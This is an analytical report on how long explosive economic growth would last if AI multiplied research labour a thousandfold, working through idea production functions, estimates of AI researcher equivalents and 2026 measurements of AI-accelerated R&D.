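# Explosive growth from a thousandfold increase in research labour: how long the transition would last and which assumptions decide it

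## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Explosive growth is a hypothetical period in which the world economy grows many times faster than it does now, by at least 30% a year on one common definition. In many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause it, AI systems first take over the work of scientists and engineers, which multiplies the amount of research in the world and makes new technologies arrive faster. Economists can use long-established equations linking research to technology to estimate how large the acceleration would be and how long it would last. The results depend heavily on a few assumptions, and economists using much the same equations have reached answers decades apart.

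### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known version of the claim comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They calculate that if AI multiplied research labour roughly 1,000 times over ten years, the decade would bring more than a century's worth of technological progress. Research labour means the work, by people or AI systems, that produces new ideas and technologies, counted in equivalents of a human researcher. The calculation leaves out laboratories, experiments and the time experiments take, so they raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for these. They regard even that as well within reach, because in their conservative scenario AI research labour grows about fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in ten years. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is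 more likely than not.

The decade begins soon after AI systems together match the research output of all human researchers, whenever that happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years before technological progress speeds up.

The "century" here is an amount of technological progress. Over roughly the past hundred years, the number of researchers grew about 4% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the improvement in technology at 1.25% a year. A hundred years at that pace, which this report calls normal progress, multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. Any gain in technology can then be expressed as a number of years of normal progress. Without AI, a century of normal progress might take much longer than a hundred years, because slowing population growth also slows the supply of new researchers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*,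 considers stagnation this century highly plausible for that reason.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the speed by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. About 200 days would then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb.

### Technology, levels and growth rates

Technology level, written A, here means how much output a given quantity of inputs yields. If a bakery with the same staff, ovens and flour makes 10% more bread than last year because someone found a better way to run it, its A has risen by 10%. For a whole economy, economists take the growth of output, subtract the growth that extra workers and machines account for, and call the remainder total factor productivity (TFP) growth. This remainder includes more than the effects of inventions. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts US TFP growth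 since 1950 at about 1.3% a year and attributes roughly 0.3 percentage points of it to people and resources moving to where they produce more, though he treats the 0.3 figure as very uncertain.

Jones argues that more researchers make everybody richer, and not just themselves, because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. The economist Paul Romer built this property into growth theory in 1990. Equipping a million workers with computers takes a million computers, but a spreadsheet program needs writing only once for all of them to use it simultaneously. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for machines it depends on the number per head. Ideas also cross borders, so the estimate concerns the research labour of the whole world.

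A change can raise the level of technology or its growth rate, and the distinction matters more over long periods. If an economy's technology gets a single 10% boost and then grows at its old rate, it stays 10% above where it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. If the growth rate instead rises permanently from 1.25% to 2.5% a year, technology after a century is 3.4 times as high as it would have been.

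Level effects can still be large and slow to play out. In Jones's accounting, more schooling, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research explain most of the growth in US income per person since 1950. None of these can increase forever, since time in school is limited by lifespan and the share of people in research can't exceed 100%. Yet together they kept American growth above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. So even if we knew that a thousandfold rise in research labour would have only a level effect, we would still know very little about how dramatic the transition would be.

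### The idea production function

Jones and MacAskill and Moorhouse both use an equation called the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The left side of the equation is the speed of progress, as a percentage per year. S is effective research effort, which combines research labour with whatever else research needs, such as equipment. In the simplest version, S is the number of researchers. The constant α is set so that today's effort produces today's growth, and it cancels when two levels of effort are compared. The disputes are about the two exponents.

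The duplication parameter, λ, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort at one time rises by 1%. It is normally below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. Manufacturers can always double their output by doubling their inputs and repeating the same process, but a second copy of the same blueprint adds almost no value. With λ at 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, twice as many researchers make progress 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it about 32 times as fast.

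The idea-difficulty parameter, β, is the percentage by which progress slows when the technology level rises by 1% and effort stays the same. This slowdown is usually attributed to people finding the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4. If the technology level doubles, the same researchers make progress at 2^(−2.4), or about 19%, of the old speed. With λ at 0.75, the world would need about nine times as many researchers to restore the old speed by adding researchers alone.

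These penalties take effect at different times. Overlap depends on how many researchers are working at once, so a sudden thousandfold increase would bring the full penalty on the first day. The penalty from ideas getting harder to find starts at zero and grows with every advance. A large increase in research labour should therefore produce a burst of progress that fades, unless research labour keeps growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

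### Why growth stayed steady while research expanded

The main reason for including β comes from the historical record. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared US productivity growth with the number of skilled researchers that the country's spending on research and other intellectual property could pay for. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth stayed level or declined instead of rising with it, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41. Computer chips show the same pattern, with each doubling of transistor density taking more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

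*What if we could automate invention?*, an article on growth theory in the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, gives an example of how growth can stay steady even when each advance takes more work than the last. Suppose each step up in technology takes twice as much inventors' work as the step before, and the number of inventors doubles every century. Technology then advances one step per century indefinitely. If the number of inventors stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the last.

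In the idea production function, the same balance gives a steady growth rate equal to λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β. With the values above, that is 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which is exactly normal progress. This match is not evidence for the equation, because Bloom and colleagues chose β to fit the same historical period. The formula implies that permanently faster technology growth requires permanently faster growth in research effort, so a single increase, however large, has only a level effect.

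For example, if research effort doubled overnight and then resumed its 4% annual growth, technology growth would jump from 1.25% to about 2.1% a year. As technology moved ahead of its old path, new ideas would become harder to find and growth would fall back towards 1.25%. It would reach that rate when technology was about 24% above the old path, because the greater difficulty of finding ideas would then slow progress as much as the extra researchers sped it up. That 24% lead equals about 17 years of normal progress.

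Steady growth is fairly new. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe it as an anomaly in the longer run of history. By Davidson's figures, annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. He explains the acceleration by a feedback loop in which ideas raised output, output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer societies began to have fewer children. AI might restore it, because an economy can build more AI systems as it grows richer.

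### How fast, how long and how far

Research labour can increase in a step, which multiplies it at once, or in a ramp, which spreads the same multiplication over years. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a ramp in mind, with research effort roughly doubling every year for a decade. In a step of the same size, all the additional researchers are at work from the start, so the early years look quite different. The transition is the period in which growth stays above some stated multiple of its old rate. If the old rate is 1.25% a year, a threshold of twice that rate is 2.5% and a threshold of ten times is 12.5%.

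People who argue about such a transition often have different quantities in mind: the peak speed of progress, how long progress stays fast, or how far technology gets in total. Progress at a hundred times the normal pace for one year, ten times for ten years, or twice for fifty years all adds up to a hundred years of normal progress. A forecast of the peak speed does not determine how long progress stays fast. Jones calculates that if growth starts at 4% and the long-run rate is 1%, growth falls halfway back to that rate in about 7 years when β is 3, and in 112 years when β is 0.2, his figure for computer chips.

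Explosive growth usually refers to output. Davidson defines it as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, and cites a related benchmark of 20 to 30%, roughly ten times today's rate. A participant in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, calculates that ten years of income growth at 20% a year would equal about 90 years at the twentieth century's 2%. The same participant doubts that growth models hold so far outside the experience they were based on, a reasonable doubt about every number in this field. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that even if technological development accelerated by orders of magnitude, real GDP growth could in principle change little.

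At the fast end of the published estimates, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, report a simple simulation in which the economy reaches a singularity within six years, after AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. At the slow end, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, because the tasks left to people hold back the rest. Even when they assume the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth does not explode until around 2060.

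A singularity in this sense is a date at which a quantity in the model goes to infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He takes such a date as a sign that something missing from the model must take over beforehand, most likely a limit that flattens the curve. The curve may still describe much of the growth before that point, so a result like "within six years" can indicate how soon growth becomes very fast, but not the level at which it stops.

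An estimate of the transition proceeds in this order:

1. Define the increase: what counts as research labour, what baseline it multiplies, and whether it comes as a step or a ramp.
2. Choose a growth model and compute the transition with research labour as the only thing that changes.
3. Set λ and β from the historical evidence, with a range for each.
4. Limit research effort to the amount that researchers can usefully divide up and carry out at the same time.
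5. Add the inputs that do not multiply along with labour, such as experiments and equipment, and decide how easily labour can replace them.
6. Add the feedback by which better technology creates more research labour.
7. Find the ceiling at which further research adds little.
8. Convert the path of technology into GDP.

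## Defining the increase: what a thousandfold rise in research labour means

A thousandfold increase in research labour could mean the equivalent of ten million researchers or ten billion, depending on the size of the starting workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world has roughly ten million working researchers across all fields, and a thousand times that is ten billion. In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the combined staff of the companies that build the most advanced AI at around 10,000, not all of whom do research. A thousand times that workforce would be the equivalent of about ten million researchers, which would only double the world total if spread across every field.

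The thousandfold increase has to be measured from a base that matches the growth model. MacAskill and Moorhouse take their values of λ and β from the history of the whole economy, so the matching base is research labour of every kind. A thousandfold increase in AI research labour alone is a different event, though it would probably come first.

### Parity, units and timing

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade near parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. If AI labour then grows fivefold a year, total research labour, human and AI combined, passes a thousand times the human level about 4.3 years later. At the same growth rate, AI adds 20% to the human total one year before parity and only 4% two years before. AI labour could therefore grow very fast for years with almost no visible effect on the world's research.

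The size of the increase depends on the unit as much as on the base. Growth models need research labour measured in human equivalents, which MacAskill and Moorhouse define as the number of people working remotely who would make the same contribution. A copy, meaning one running instance of a model, can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as an employee on a 40-hour week. But neither the number of copies nor the hours they work measures how much research gets done.

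Even measuring AI research in human equivalents can be badly misleading. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion research-hours to match one year of output from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, or fifteen years of work by every researcher in the world. This does not mean AlphaFold multiplied the world's research fifteenfold that year, because nobody would have paid people to find most of those structures. The relevant number is how many researchers, free to work on the most valuable problems, would have added as much to progress. That number may be far smaller than the number needed to repeat the same task by hand.

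The总 amount of research labour also depends on how quickly the increase happens. If labour rises a thousandfold at once and stays there for ten years, the total is 10,000 times today's annual research labour. If it instead doubles every year for ten years, it ends at about the same level, but the total is only about 1,480 times today's annual labour, or 15% as much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a mixture of the two. Research labour first jumps by a factor of 21.5, which is 10^(1/0.75), and then grows 40% a year, ten times its normal 4%, so that technology advances at exactly ten times its normal pace for a decade. By the end of the decade, research labour is about 620 times its starting level. If it rises smoothly instead, it must end somewhat higher because it starts without the jump.

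A complete definition also specifies what happens to research labour after the tenth year. It might stay at its new level, return to growing 4% a year, or keep growing quickly. Because ideas get harder to find as technology advances, these paths lead to very different rates of progress, even though all three include the same thousandfold increase over ten years.

### From chips to researcher equivalents

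Most estimates of AI labour multiply computing power by efficiency:

AI research labour = computing power used to run models on research × research done per unit of computing power

Epoch AI worked through a version of this for OpenAI in October 2025, counting workers of every kind:

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, available for running its models. In practice these could perform around 10^25 operations a day.
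2. GPT-5, its main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. The chips could therefore produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. After comparing this with data on ChatGPT's use, Epoch AI settled on about 19 trillion.
3. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of human work therefore corresponds to between 0.8 and 8 million tokens.
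4. Dividing 19 trillion by those figures gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

The estimated number of workers depends mainly on the third step, the conversion to workers. Epoch AI also based a conversion on the speed of human thought, taken as 380 words a minute or about 240,000 tokens a day, which gives 80 million workers. Combining the two methods produced a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. An older method divides the available computing power by a rough figure for the human brain, 10^15 operations a second, and gives about 100,000 workers.

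The top of Epoch AI's interval is 750 times the bottom, so the uncertainty about the starting level is nearly as large as the thousandfold increase. A reported number of "AI researchers" is therefore of little use without the conversion used to calculate it.

Epoch AI counted only work on tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and included the chips that were serving ChatGPT's users, so the 7 million is not a number of researchers either. If 5% of that capacity went to research, to take an illustrative share, the estimate would fall to 350,000 and would still leave out every research task that GPT-5 could not do.

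### How fast the supply grows

Using growth rates avoids part of this problem, because an error in converting tokens to researchers cancels out if it is the same factor every year.

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. They multiplied a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing power for running models. They based the efficiency figure mainly on prices. The price of using a model that reached a given score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about $0.04 less than three years later. They assumed that all the gains go into running more copies of equally capable models, and that research effort rises in proportion to the number of copies. They grant that the second assumption is open to disagreement.

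The paper's conservative case, fivefold yearly growth after parity, assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from getting bigger and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Under these assumptions, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power twofold. A later passage puts the low end of the ten-year increase at ten billion times, but the paper's table gives ten million.

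More recent figures do not show a slowdown. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, in a September 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Josh You's November figures, in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, show spending on computing power growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Multiplying the two rates implies growth of about 52-fold a year at Anthropic and 39-fold at OpenAI.

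That product is probably too high as an estimate for the world, because it covers two of the fastest-growing buyers and much of their spending goes to training and experiments instead of running models. The 2025 calculation multiplied falling prices by growing computing power, which involves a small double count because cheaper hardware is one reason prices fell. Using spending instead of computing power avoids this.

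Critics of the 2025 extrapolation object to multiplying the growth rates because the rates are not independent. If algorithms stop improving, investors have less reason to buy chips, so both rates would fall together. If yearly efficiency gains fell from tenfold to threefold and growth in computing power fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold, the product would drop from 25 to 4.5. Many technologies also improve quickly at first and then slow down, as genome sequencing did.

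The comparison with people is also uneven. AI's growth rate includes better software and hardware, while the human rate of 4% leaves out the better tools that human researchers get every year. The paper divides 2,400% by 4% to claim that AI effort grows 600 times faster than human effort. If growth is measured by how often each doubles, the ratio is about 82.

The best reply is that the argument needs far less than 25-fold growth a year. A thousandfold increase over ten years requires labour to double each year, and even the stricter requirement of a 10,000-fold increase, which allows for slow experiments and scarce equipment, requires only 2.5-fold annual growth. Growth would still exceed both rates under the combined slowdown in the example above. Better tools might make human research effort grow several percent a year faster than the headcount suggests, but that would barely narrow such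 a large gap. The trends in computing power have also continued through many tenfold increases, so the trends alone give little reason to expect them to stop at the next one.

This reply works for growth after parity, but it can't show that parity will arrive, or that much growth will remain when it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the largest training runs to hit power and other limits after growing another 10,000-fold, likely within a decade. If AI needs most of that growth to match human researchers, much less will be left for the decade after that.

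### What laboratories measured in 2026

The most detailed evidence of how much research AI already does comes from Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and examining internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

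The main measurement uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

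METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is less than half once growth in computing power for experiments is counted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, accept METR's figures and infer from them that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

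A 1.7-fold or twofold speed-up in progress implies a considerably larger increase in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much larger. AI capabilities depend on the computing power used in training and on better algorithms. If training computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

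Better algorithms come from researchers and from experiments, which need their own computing power. If the two matter equally and experiments grow only as fast as before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase because months of faster progress have also used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

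A doubling of overall progress can imply about a fivefold or a fortyfold increase in research labour, depending on the model used to convert one into the other. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that progress would double if every researcher worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had claimed that a doubling would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Greenblatt, who is very sceptical of this claim, takes it to mean an uplift of around fortyfold.

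Even a tenfold increase in research labour at the leading companies would be small on the world scale. If all 10,000 people there were researchers and AI let each do the work of ten, the gain would equal 90,000 more researchers, less than 1% of the world's ten million.

Measures of individual output are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it doesn't account for the code's quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic expects the true multiple to be somewhat lower.

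There are good reasons to discount such polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to judge their own speed-up accurately. A METR study of coding, cited by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks those numbers are too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

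Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ and how much of their research budget goes on capital instead of people. These measures would help because benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), OpenAI, like Anthropic, now reports some measures of this kind, including productivity per contributor and the speed of experiments.

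### When more researchers are not better researchers

Cotra thinks of a tenfold uplift as closer to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She warns against picturing it as a team of ten behind every researcher, because ten people get less than ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched the effect by hiring any number of people. A thousandfold increase from faster researchers would therefore be worth more than one from additional researchers.

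Skill is even harder to replace with more workers. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat "the world", a team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that counting copies understates AI's potential, because developers can spend their gains on smarter models instead of more copies, and the best human researchers in some fields are already hundreds of times as productive as their peers. The game also counts against their argument for as long as AI lags behind the best people at some part of research, such as choosing which problem to attack, because a million mediocre judges may do worse than one good one.

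An experiment described by Anthropic shows how hard it is to convert AI work into an equivalent amount of human labour. Two human researchers spent about a week on an AI safety problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the people, but it is unclear whether ten times as many people would have reached the same result. Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

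Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n copies estimate which of two projects is more promising, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers is as good as averaging this many independent answers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent judges, and a million copies are worth no more than ten. The formula applies when copies answer the same question, not when they work on different tasks, though there are limits on how far research can be divided. But it still applies when the copies decide which tasks to divide. If every copy overrates the same kind of project, adding copies will not correct the error. Using models trained in different ways would help to the extent that it lowers the correlation.

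The most serious error in these estimates is to assume that AI labour can do every research task. Suppose people still have to choose the problems and judge the results, and this takes 5% of the human time a project used to need. With the same number of people, the world could run at most twenty times as many projects, however many AI researchers were available. For a thousandfold increase, the part that only people can do would have to shrink to 0.1% of the original work, or about two hours in a 2,000-hour year.

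## Calculating the transition when only research labour changes

The simplest estimate assumes that AI can do every research task and that new ideas require only research labour. A thousandfold increase in labour then raises effective research effort, S, a thousandfold. Even under these generous assumptions, economists' models give different results. Technology could grow faster for ever, surge and then return to its old pace, or make little lasting gain.

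### What the growth theories predict

Paul Romer's 1990 model amounts to setting β to zero in the idea production function. A 1% improvement then takes the same effort however advanced technology is, so the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers. A thousandfold increase would raise technology growth from 1.25% to 1,250% a year and keep it there. If λ is 0.75 instead of Romer's 1, the growth rate would rise by a factor of 1,000^0.75, or about 178, to 222% a year. These rates compound continuously, so after ten years at 222%, technology would be about 4.5 billion times its starting level.

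This is hard to reconcile with the past century. With β at zero and λ at 0.75, the 23-fold rise in US research effort since the 1930s should have raised productivity growth about tenfold, but productivity growth didn't rise at all. Jones rejects a β of zero for computer chips for the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that ideas are not getting harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reviews a study by Klüppel and Knott, who measured research productivity more directly and obtained estimates equivalent to a β slightly below zero. But Klüppel and Knott also put λ at −0.1. Taken literally, that means a thousandfold increase in researchers would halve the speed of progress. They suspect that the organisation of research has deteriorated, for instance because firms and universities do too much research and too little development.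 Together, their two estimates do not support the idea that more researchers bring permanently faster growth.

In 1995 Jones kept the structure of Romer's model but made β positive, so that adding researchers speeds up progress temporarily and leaves technology at a permanently higher level. This fits the historical record, but Trammell and Korinek point out that the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, not whether both are high or both are close to zero. The ratio is enough to calculate the size of the permanent gain, but how quickly it arrives depends on the two values separately.

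A rival explanation of the same record is that growing economies spread their research over more products. If the number of researchers and the number of product lines both rise 23-fold, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Extra research labour then produces a one-off gain from a wider range of products, but no lasting rise in growth. The main evidence comes from Ang and Madsen, who studied 26 countries between 1870 and 2010. Almeida and colleagues report that they estimated a β of only about 0.02 and concluded that growing product variety had cancelled out the effect of the extra research that came with larger populations.

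The chip data show that researchers needed more effort to improve a single product, which is evidence against this explanation but does not refute it. Inventors can switch to a new product when an old one is exhausted, so each product can get harder to improve without the economy as a whole running short of ideas.

It is also unclear whether AI researchers would repeat the pattern. In the past, the number of researchers grew along with the population, and the additional people also started businesses and bought things. AI researchers would not add customers in the same way. If the number of products depends on the number of people, a thousandfold increase in research labour would put about a thousand times as many researchers on each product. Growth would then jump unless the extra researchers had almost nothing useful to do.

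Some product-line models assume that the extra researchers would have almost nothing to do. Trammell and Korinek describe versions in which growth cannot exceed a fixed rate however many researchers there are, perhaps because some experiments have to be done in sequence. AI could then raise growth to that rate but no higher.

MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a milder variant, in which the speed of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort and ideas never get harder to find. A ten-millionfold increase in effort then raises growth about 13-fold, and by the same formula a thousandfold increase raises it about sixfold. They concede that this variant no longer clearly produces a tenfold acceleration, especially if ideas also get harder to find. Their doubt is justified, because with β returned to 2.4, a ten-millionfold increase spread over a decade would bring only about 38 years of normal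 progress in that decade.

In other models, the need for profit limits growth. A firm profits from a better process only until someone finds an even better one. If improvements arrive faster, each is profitable for a shorter time, and firms stop investing before growth explodes. Trammell and Korinek cite a model in which partly automating research even slows growth, because AI speeds up one of two stages of invention and so shortens the monopoly that rewards work on the other. The argument is weaker if AI makes research much cheaper, since an invention that costs less to develop needs less profit to be worth making.

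The evidence favours Jones's model strongly over Romer's and only moderately over the product-line models. Jones's model is therefore a sensible baseline, provided the analysis also allows for a much weaker response.

### The effect of a thousandfold step

Suppose research labour rises M-fold overnight and then keeps growing at its old 4% a year. The technology level A is 1 when the jump happens, and g is the normal growth rate of 1.25%. λ and β stay at 0.75 and 2.4.

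Before the step, technology grows at g. The step multiplies its speed by M^λ. After that, 4% growth in labour adds 0.75 × 4%, or 3%, to the speed each year, while every advance in technology reduces it:

growth rate of A = g × M^λ × e^(0.03t) × A^(−β)

The 3% is also equal to β × g, because in normal times the growth of research labour exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The quantity A^β measures that difficulty: when A^β has doubled, the same research effort makes progress half as fast. It grows β times as fast as A does, so its increase per year is β × A^β × (growth rate of A). Substituting the equation above makes A cancel out:

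yearly increase in A^β = βg × M^λ × e^(βgt)

Adding this up from the day of the step gives the whole path:

A^β(t) = 1 + M^λ × (e^(βgt) − 1)

With M equal to 1, the formula reduces to normal growth at 1.25% a year, as it should. With M equal to 1,000, M^λ is about 178 and the path looks like this:

| Years after the step | Technology growth per year | Technology level (start = 1) | Years of normal progress so far | Lead over the old path, in years |
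|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 222% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 36% | 2.2 | 62 | 61 |
| 2 | 20% | 2.8 | 83 | 81 |
| 5 | 8.7% | 4.1 | 113 | 108 |
| 10 | 4.7% | 5.6 | 138 | 128 |
| 25 | 2.4% | 9.1 | 177 | 152 |
| 50 | 1.6% | 14.6 | 214 | 164 |

Growth starts at 222% a year, as in the Romer case, but falls to 36% within a year. It stays above ten times its normal rate for 3.3 years and above twice its normal rate for about 23 years. In the long run, technology settles at 8.7 times its old path (M^(λ/β) = 1,000^0.3125), a lead of about 173 years of normal progress. Technology gains half of that lead, measured on a logarithmic scale, in the first 2.4 years.

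The first row of results is implausible as a forecast, because sixty-two years of progress in twelve months would require a thousand times as many researchers to find useful work immediately, without waiting for one another's results. The later rows depend less on the exact timing of the early work.

The time that growth spends above k times its normal rate also has a simple formula:

time above k times normal = [ln(k/(k − 1)) + ln(1 − M^(−λ))] / (βg)

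For a thousandfold step, the second logarithm shortens the result by only about 0.2 years. For any step much larger than the minimum needed to reach k times normal growth at all, a good approximation is therefore:

time above k times normal ≈ ln(k/(k − 1)) / (βg)

Once M, the factor by which research labour increases, is large, raising it further hardly lengthens the transition. Growth stays above ten times normal for 3.3 years after a thousandfold increase and 3.5 years after a millionfold one, and above twice normal for 22.9 and 23.1 years respectively. After a hundredfold increase, growth stays above ten times normal for 2.4 years and above twice normal for 22 years.

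This happens because a larger workforce uses up the easier ideas sooner. A few years after a large step, whatever its size, growth is close to 1/(βt), where t is the number of years since the step. After three years, this approximation gives 13.9%, and the full formula for a thousandfold step gives 13.7%.

Extra researchers raise the peak and the eventual level. Each tenfold increase in M adds about 58 years to the final lead, so the lead is 115 years for a hundredfold increase and 345 for a millionfold one. Almost all of the difference arises at the very beginning. How long fast growth would last therefore depends more on β than on whether AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold or a millionfold.

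The uncertainty that Trammell and Korinek describe also matters here. If both parameters are halved, to a λ of 0.375 and a β of 1.2, the equation still fits the same historical growth rates and gives the same final lead of 173 years. But growth starts at 17% a year instead of 222%, and the first decade brings 77 years of normal progress instead of 138. The transition is also longer, with growth above twice its normal rate for 41 years. Two economists could therefore agree on the historical growth rates and the final lead but disagree about whether a century of progress would fit into a decade.

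The growth of research labour after the step has less effect at first. If labour stays at a thousand times its old level instead of growing 4% a year, the first decade still brings 133 years of progress, and growth exceeds ten times its normal rate for 3.1 years. The constant-labour path diverges later, with growth dropping below twice its normal rate after about 16 years and below its normal rate after 33, then continuing to fall towards zero.

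### Spreading the increase over ten years

A gradual increase is more realistic than a sudden one, because AI labour takes time to build up. If total research labour grows 99.5% a year, it reaches a thousand times its starting level in ten years. The same method then gives 81 years of normal progress in that decade, compared with 138 for the sudden increase.

The ramp gets 58% of the step's progress from far fewer researcher-years, because fewer researchers overlap in the early years.

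Most of the progress under the ramp comes late, almost the reverse of the step. The first five years bring 18 years of normal progress and the next five bring 63. Technology growth rises steadily to about 20% a year at the end of the decade. If research labour then returns to 4% annual growth, technology growth falls below ten times its normal rate about 16 months later. By then it has spent 5.3 years above that threshold, longer than after the step, even though its peak is less than a tenth as high. It stays above twice its normal rate for about 29 years.

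An observer halfway through such a ramp could easily underestimate it, because technology would be only about 13 years ahead of its old path even though research labour would have grown about 32-fold.

Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, and ten more years at the same pace would multiply it about 4,100-fold. If research labour grew in proportion, the decade would bring about 108 years of normal progress without any further improvement in software. This result depends on two large assumptions, that AI software matches the human brain and that research keeps a constant share of the chips.

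### Checking the 620-fold and 50-fold figures

MacAskill and Moorhouse's 620-fold path consists of a 21.5-fold jump in research effort and ten years of 40% growth. The 40% follows from the growth equation. When technology grows at 12.5% a year, ideas become 2.4 × 12.5%, or 30%, harder to find each year, and research effort must grow at 30% / 0.75, or 40%, a year to offset this. Ten years at that rate multiply effort by 1.4^10, or about 29, and multiplying this by the 21.5-fold jump gives about 620.

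The derivation is sound except for the last calculation, which compounds the 40% annually. The growth equation uses continuous rates, and 40% a year compounded continuously is a 49% increase each year. Over the decade, this growth multiplies effort about 55-fold, which raises the required increase in labour from 620-fold to roughly 1,180-fold. Labour that follows the 620-fold path delivers about 89 years of progress, not 100.

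The correction is larger if research effort ramps up smoothly. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that research effort would have to grow at "around 100%" a year, or about a thousandfold over the decade. The earlier ramp calculation gives 81 years of progress at that rate. A full century of progress would take growth of about 121% a year, or a 2,700-fold increase.

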